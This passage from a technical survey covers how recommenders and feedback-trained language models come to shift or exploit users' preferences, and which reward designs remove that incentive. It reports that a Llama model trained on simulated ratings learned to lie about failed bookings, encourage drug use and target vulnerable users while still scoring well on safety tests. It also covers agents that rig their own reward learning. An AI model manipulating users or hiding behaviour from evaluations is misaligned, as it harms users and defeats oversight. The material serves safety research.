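Other experiments train a recommender directly on long-term reward and test whether it finds a shift in users' preferences that the designers have made possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The system earns a reward of 1 for every click, with a discount factor of 0.999. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of posts from each of the other two sources. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%.

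The break-even calculation shows how little polarization this requires. If the system begins by showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.3 clicks on average. If this raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fraction $x$, it gains $0.4x$ clicks at each of the other 29 steps. The recommendation therefore pays when

$$29 \times 0.4x > 0.3, \quad\text{that is, when } x \text{ is above about } 2.6\%.$$

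The discount factor hardly changes this figure, but the calculation assumes the system already knows the user's type. The paper doesn't give the average size of the polarizing factor, so we can't tell how far above the threshold it is.

With left-wing users, the trained system tried out left-wing and centrist posts in roughly the first quarter of the episode, switched mainly to right-wing posts in the second quarter, and showed mostly left-wing posts in the second half. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. The simulation didn't allow centrists to become polarized, and the system mostly showed them centrist posts. The system used the same strategies with types of user that were absent from training.

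Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a simple alternative that chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to the one with the highest click rate. The alternative earned similar totals. They take this as a sign that training settles on the polarizing policy even when others do about as well. But on average, a third of the random choices show a partisan user the opposing side, so the alternative also polarizes people. A better test would compare the trained system with the best policy that never shows partisans the opposing side.

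Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the horizon and discount factor the same throughout. Whether a preference shift was possible, and how much reward it lost and gained, depended only on the type of user, and they built the polarization into the model. The simulated click probabilities are the model's only representation of what people want, so a change in preferences means a change in those probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to an optimal policy, while the deep learning versions used at industrial scale have no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore better evidence that polarization is optimal in this model than that a deployed system would learn to polarize users.

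In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) varied the horizon by training one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-term engagement, both with the same kind of simulated user. Each simulated user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and an item's value depends on how closely it lines up with that direction. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. They also choose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

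The researchers scored the content users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

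The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more real-time reward by moving users far from where they started and gathering them in one region of the circle. What users ended up choosing had almost no value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender, which had a one-step horizon, moved users in the same direction but much less.

A recommender may be able to find such a shift without first trying it on people. In another test, the researchers learned a model of users from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions that other recommenders had produced. They then trained a long-horizon recommender on that model and evaluated it on the original simulated users. It scored 6.40 by users' preferences at the time and −1.24 by their initial preferences. It produced less engagement than the recommender trained directly on those users, but its choices matched their initial preferences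 even less well.

These are changes in the simulated preferences themselves, which the researchers could measure exactly. However, the researchers built in both the gain and the way preferences respond to content, and they say they chose the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They used this environment mainly to test a penalty for shifting preferences. The comparison shows that horizon length can matter a great deal, but the size of the difference doesn't carry over to real users.

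### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot can influence its users, and those same users may supply its feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the current model talked to the users, and a method called KTO adjusted it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. The next round used the adjusted model.

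| Setting | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Encourage harmful wishes, such as using drugs |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Say that a failed booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a harmful act | 2 | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |

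The model learned these strategies within a few rounds of training. It had behaved almost entirely acceptably at the start, except in some of the advice conversations, and KTO could reinforce only replies that came up in random sampling. This makes it harder to assume that a model won't learn an influencing strategy in training, at least when it can carry out the strategy in a single reply.

Keeping conversations this short would prevent only slow shifts in preferences. Natural Bob scores his own conversion by his old preferences, but users who rate a reply after reading it judge it with whatever mood or belief it has just produced. The model can then gain reward from influencing the user in the same turn, without first losing reward that it has to recover.

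The settings differ in what changes about the user. In the therapy-style and political conversations, users arrive with the wish or opinion that the model learns to support, so the higher ratings don't require a change in preferences. In the booking conversations, the model changes what the user believes. That is a change of preference state only if the term covers anything that affects a person's ratings. The advice setting is closest to a preference shift, because users start out undecided and the model makes them more likely to act. But the change there was in users' behavior and feedback, and Williams and colleagues programmed the harmful act to lead to a good experience, which can raise later ratings. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

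Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward harmful replies, reducing it to 2% in the therapy-style conversations. They gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the others details suggesting independence. The model learned to use these cues, encouraging harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

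Such a small minority is enough if the model can tell users apart. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply gains $g$ in reward from a vulnerable user and loses $c$ from anyone else. If the model had to treat everyone alike, harmful replies would raise its average reward only if $0.02g > 0.98c$, which requires $g$ to be more than 49 times $c$. If it can tell users apart, it can give harmful replies only to vulnerable users, which raises its reward for any positive $g$. Averaging gains and losses over all users can therefore hide an incentive that applies to a few of them.

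Targeting also makes the influence harder to detect. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety examples during training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behavior only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

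## Changing the reward so that the shift no longer pays

A designer who can't find a safe horizon, or can't tell which horizon training uses, can instead change the reward the agent gets from shifting the person's preferences. The simplest way is to penalize the shift.

### Penalties

Take a shift that is certain to succeed, needs one step and lasts. A discounting agent loses $c$ at the first step and gains $g$ at every later one. If the designer adds a one-time charge $P$ when the person's preferences change, the advantage of the shift becomes

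$$-c - P + \frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma},$$

so the shift loses reward only if $P$ is more than $\gamma g/(1-\gamma) - c$. This threshold grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no fixed charge works for every discount factor. A known horizon has the same problem, since the charge must then exceed $(H-1)g - c$.

The designer could instead charge $\lambda$ for every step the person spends away from their natural preferences. The gain per step then falls from $g$ to $g - \lambda$, and the shift stops paying once

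$$\lambda \ge g - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is always below $g$, so a charge of $g$ per step is enough at any discount factor. The table uses Bob's values of $c = 110$ and $g = 90$.

| Discount factor | One-time charge needed | Charge per step needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 77.8 |
| 0.99 | 8,800 | 88.9 |
| 0.999 | 89,800 | 89.9 |

A penalty of 90 per step lowers influenced Bob's best score from 100 to 10, which is also natural Bob's best score. This has the same effect as choosing a scale on which both selves score equally when satisfied, and it is just as open to dispute. The designer also has to know $g$, or an upper limit on it, for every preference state the agent could produce.

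The penalty also needs a reference point. If it applies whenever the person's preferences differ from their initial ones, the agent is penalized for natural changes too, and may gain by preventing them. Suppose a person left alone would permanently acquire a new taste at the next step. Apart from the penalty of $\lambda$ per step, the agent earns the same from either taste, but it can prevent the change by giving up $u$ points per step. Preventing the change loses $u/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and allowing it loses $\gamma\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent prevents it whenever $u < \gamma\lambda$. With $\lambda = 90$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it would give up almost 81 points per step to stop a harmless change. To avoid this, the designer must penalize only departures from the preferences the person would have had at that step without the agent, which nobody can observe.

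In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues use a penalty with both reference points. They measure how much more a user values the chosen items under the preferences the system has produced than under the initial or natural ones. Subtracting these differences from engagement, and rescaling, gives an objective that scores every step three times:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(R_{\theta_t} + \nu_1 R_{\theta_0} + \nu_2 R_{\theta_t^{\text{nat}}}\Big)\right],$$

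where $\theta_t^{\text{nat}}$ is the natural preference state at step $t$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. In their experiments all three scores had equal weight.

For Bob, the initial and natural preferences are the same. With $\nu = \nu_1 + \nu_2$, the gain from each later showing is $90 - 110\nu$, so influence never brings a net gain once $\nu$ reaches about 0.82. With equal weights, $\nu$ is 2 and each later showing loses 130. The size of this penalty per step comes from natural Bob's objections, so the designer doesn't have to estimate $g$ separately. But a mild objection produces a small penalty. The person who scores inaction and influence at 5 and 0 in one state, and at 25 and 20 in the other, objects by only 5 points. Influence then gains $(15 - 5\nu)(H-1)$ points, so the incentive remains with equal weights.

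In the simulation, the penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's score, measured by users' current preferences, to 5.28, a little less than a short-sighted recommender scored with no penalty. Its score rose from about zero to 6.21 when measured by users' initial preferences, and from about −1 to 4.57 when measured by their natural preferences.

Natural drift is the hardest part to supply. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of a user who could see all available content and fully control how their own tastes developed, but they settle for those a user would develop with random recommendations. A random feed still affects people, even though it has no goal. In the simulation, it moved users in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. The method also requires a model of how preferences change, learned from past interactions, and a known rule for how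 users choose given their preferences. The learned model ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but overestimated the scores of the harmful ones. For an unpenalized recommender trained on the model itself, it estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36.

### Changing whose preferences count

A designer can also replace real-time reward instead of adding a penalty to it. The table shows the best actions for Bob over a session of several steps under each of five alternatives from the DR-MDP paper by Carroll and colleagues.

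| Objective | Effect on the comparison | If Bob starts natural | If Bob starts influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Later scores from a new self no longer count | Leave him alone | Show the content throughout |
| Preferences under natural drift | The same | Leave him alone | Show it once, then stop |
| Real-time reward with no influence allowed | Excludes the shift, whatever its gain | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
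| One-step reward | Ignores every later gain | Leave him alone | Show the content throughout |
| No self worse off than under inaction | One self's gain can't offset another's loss | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Scoring everything by the person's *final* preferences would encourage the shift. Converted Bob approves of his own conversion, so this scoring removes the penalty for influencing him and leaves the gain. The system would convert him even with a horizon of one step.

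#### Initial preferences and the poet

Natural Bob scores every showing at −100, including those after his conversion. If only his initial preferences count, the gain of 90 per step becomes a loss of 110, and the agent doesn't benefit from influencing him at any horizon.

The same rule can keep people from changing preferences they would be better off without. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and it would change him back if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since he may ask to stay as he is. In their cooking game, a robot that serves the initial preferences of a player who loves plates would stop the player from delivering a single onion, even when the onion would raise the team's score. Delivering it would make the player like onions more and deliver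 fewer plates.

Initial preferences can also favour changing the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI assistant could push Derek into the life of a poet, which he wants now but would come to hate. Suppose that ambitious Derek scores each step of encouragement towards poetry at 10 and each step without it at 0, and that Derek the poet scores each step of encouragement at −10. Over ten steps, encouraging him earns 100 by his initial preferences. If he becomes a poet after the first step, it earns $10 - 90 = -80$ by real-time reward. A system that maximized real-time reward would therefore leave him alone, which earns 0.

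The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences itself. The change comes with the life that his initial self wanted, and the objective ignores what he thinks of that life afterwards. The assistant would behave the same way even if Derek the poet scored his life at −1,000 per step.

Clickbait works similarly. A trusting reader scores it above news, so a recommender that uses only that reader's scores shows clickbait at every step. By those scores, ten steps are worth 120 points, but the real total is 21 because the reader becomes disillusioned and scores clickbait lower.

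#### Natural drift

The natural-drift objective weights each self's score by the chance that the person would be that self at that step if left alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

This loosens the lock-in. When Bob starts out influenced, he would return to his natural state after one step if left alone, so the system shows him the content once and then stops. But it stops only if it plans the whole session in advance. If it replans at every step, it treats his current state as the starting point each time and keeps him influenced.

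The weights can also lead the system to convert someone too early. Suppose that the influenced state is permanent, and that natural Bob has a 10% chance per step of entering it on his own. By the sixth step, the chance that he would still be natural is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Showing the content then has a weighted score of $-100 \times 0.59 + 100 \times 0.41 \approx -18$, and doing nothing has a weighted score of $10 \times 0.59 - 100 \times 0.41 \approx -35$. The system therefore shows the content from the sixth step onward, whichever state Bob is in, although he would probably still have disliked it.

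Nor does this objective help Derek, who would remain ambitious if left alone. His assistant still pushes him into poetry.

#### Forbidding influence

A stricter approach keeps real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. The agent can then get at most $V^{\text{nat}}$, so by construction there is no influence incentive, and Derek's assistant leaves him alone.

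The rule forbids good influence as well as bad. Diana's trainer could never nudge her, and a therapy chatbot could not change how a patient thinks. If Bob were drifting towards conspiracy theories on his own, the system could do nothing to make him less likely to end up believing them. Carroll and colleagues find that inaction is the only optimal policy under this rule in most of their examples.

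One-step reward doesn't forbid any action, but it removes the agent's later gains from shifting Derek's preferences. The agent would still push him towards poetry, because his ambitious self scores the first push highly.

#### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own, ParetoUD, which allows influence if no self objects. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total when the self in state $\theta$ scores the whole episode. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

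$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

The agent picks a Pareto efficient policy from this set, meaning that no other policy in it is better for one self without being worse for another.

Showing Bob the content $n$ times changes natural Bob's total by $-110n$ and influenced Bob's by $+200n$. Natural Bob's loss alone rules this out, however much influenced Bob gains. Because each self compares only its own totals, stretching or shifting one self's scale doesn't change which policies pass. This avoids the problem of comparing scores between selves, which affects real-time reward and any fixed penalty.

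The rule does permit some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but Taylor's current and possible future selves all agree that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may persuade Taylor either way.

The weakness is that any reachable self can veto an action, however unlikely that self is to arise. Tired Diana blocks the trainer, just as natural Bob blocks the conspiracy content. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, and that in real cases following the rule would probably often mean doing nothing.

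Requiring unanimity doesn't always protect people, either. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three, and ParetoUD recommends this. The worry lowers anxious Charlie's scores for every outcome equally, so it cancels out when he compares the plan with inaction. Yet his score for the life he is living falls from −1 to −5.

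### Agents that learn the reward while acting

These objectives assume that the agent already knows the relevant reward functions. If it has to learn them while acting, it may be able to steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when this is possible. Their agent begins with probabilities for several possible environments. A learning process then gives, for each complete history $h$ of actions and observations, a probability for each candidate reward function $R$. Averaging the candidates with these probabilities gives an expected reward function

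$$e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

They distinguish three kinds of process:

- Riggable: the agent's choice of policy can change the average of $e(h)$ over the histories that may follow.
- Unriggable: from any point onward, that average is the same under every policy.
- Uninfluenceable: the environment $\mu$ alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, $P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$ for some fixed $P(R \mid \mu)$.

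In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. The banker's reward function $R_B$ yields 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, yields 1. The type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the parents would say | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The same answer, equally likely to be either career | Uninfluenceable |
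| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career. Suppose asking the mother also subtracts 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her and earns 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent take a guaranteed loss of this kind.

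An agent may also avoid learning about its reward function. In an experiment on a small grid, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked which career to choose, but the trained agent never asked them. Its reward function therefore stayed an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. Collecting the banker's money was worth 4.9 under this mixture, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

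Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same $e(h)$ after every complete history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Constructing this counterpart may require a larger set of environments that produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

The middle row of the table shows how this works. If both parents would say "banker", let the true reward function be $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. If both would say "doctor", swap $R_B$ and $R_D$, and if they would disagree, use $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Once the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is

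$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

exactly as in the original process. The other answers work out in the same way.

Unriggability alone is a weak safeguard. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Under either rule, the reward is equally likely to require a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still switches, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

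If an agent takes Bob's preferences at the end of a session as the correct reward function, its learning process is riggable, because the agent can change which reward function it learns by converting him. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions that would have been in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

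This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and if the default is inaction, the agent leaves natural Bob alone. But the guarantee protects the reward function, not the person. Left alone, Derek would still say he wanted to be a poet. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

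### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the idea that preferences may be a "delicate" part of the state, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. In training, they reward the agent only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates the reward for each action as if the person's preferences had developed the way they would have after a default action.

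A path-specific objective differs from scoring by natural preferences because the agent also predicts the person's *behaviour* as if its action had left their preferences on the default course. In the cooking game, the robot blocked an onion because a player who had come to like onions would deliver fewer plates. With a path-specific objective, the robot ignores that change in the player, so it no longer has this reason to block the onion.

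The agent then has no incentive to change preferences in order to gain reward, but it can still change them as a side effect, as Derek's assistant would. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore also assume that the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, though proving that a system is stable remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings qualify, and point to a simulated recommender in the same paper as a counterexample. The calculation also depends on a causal model, since experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step.

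### Preferences about one's own preferences

People often have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish to lose the craving, and natural Bob may hate the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist. The reward functions in a DR-MDP don't score changes from one preference state to another, but Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing them to.

Under real-time reward, though, a score that natural Bob gave to his own conversion would count only once, like a one-time charge. An extra −700 would produce a tie over ten steps, and the system would convert him if the session had eleven. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran instead treat preferences about preferences as constraints, which later gains can't outweigh. The agent maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that meet conditions on how the person changes. They propose five:

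- The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
- The system should shift preferences only within set limits.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Looking back, converted Bob endorses what happened to him, so the second condition doesn't protect him. The fourth does if the conspiracy content is false. The third compares the candidate policy $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$:

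$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the difference at any one time.

Because the formula compares averages, it can allow a system to change some users completely. Suppose natural Bob is 0, influenced Bob is 1, and inaction is the baseline. If $\delta_{\max} = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, a system may convert a tenth of all users like Bob at the first step and keep them converted for the rest of a ten-step session. The average difference is 0.1 at each of the ten later points, so the policy meets both limits. Comparing each person with their own baseline would prevent this, but would again require knowing how that person would have changed without the system.

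Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as one possible set and leave the distance, the limits and the baseline open. A limit on influence could hinder someone who wants to change quickly, such as the smoker. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead. Choosing such a baseline means deciding which changes in a person count as improvements.
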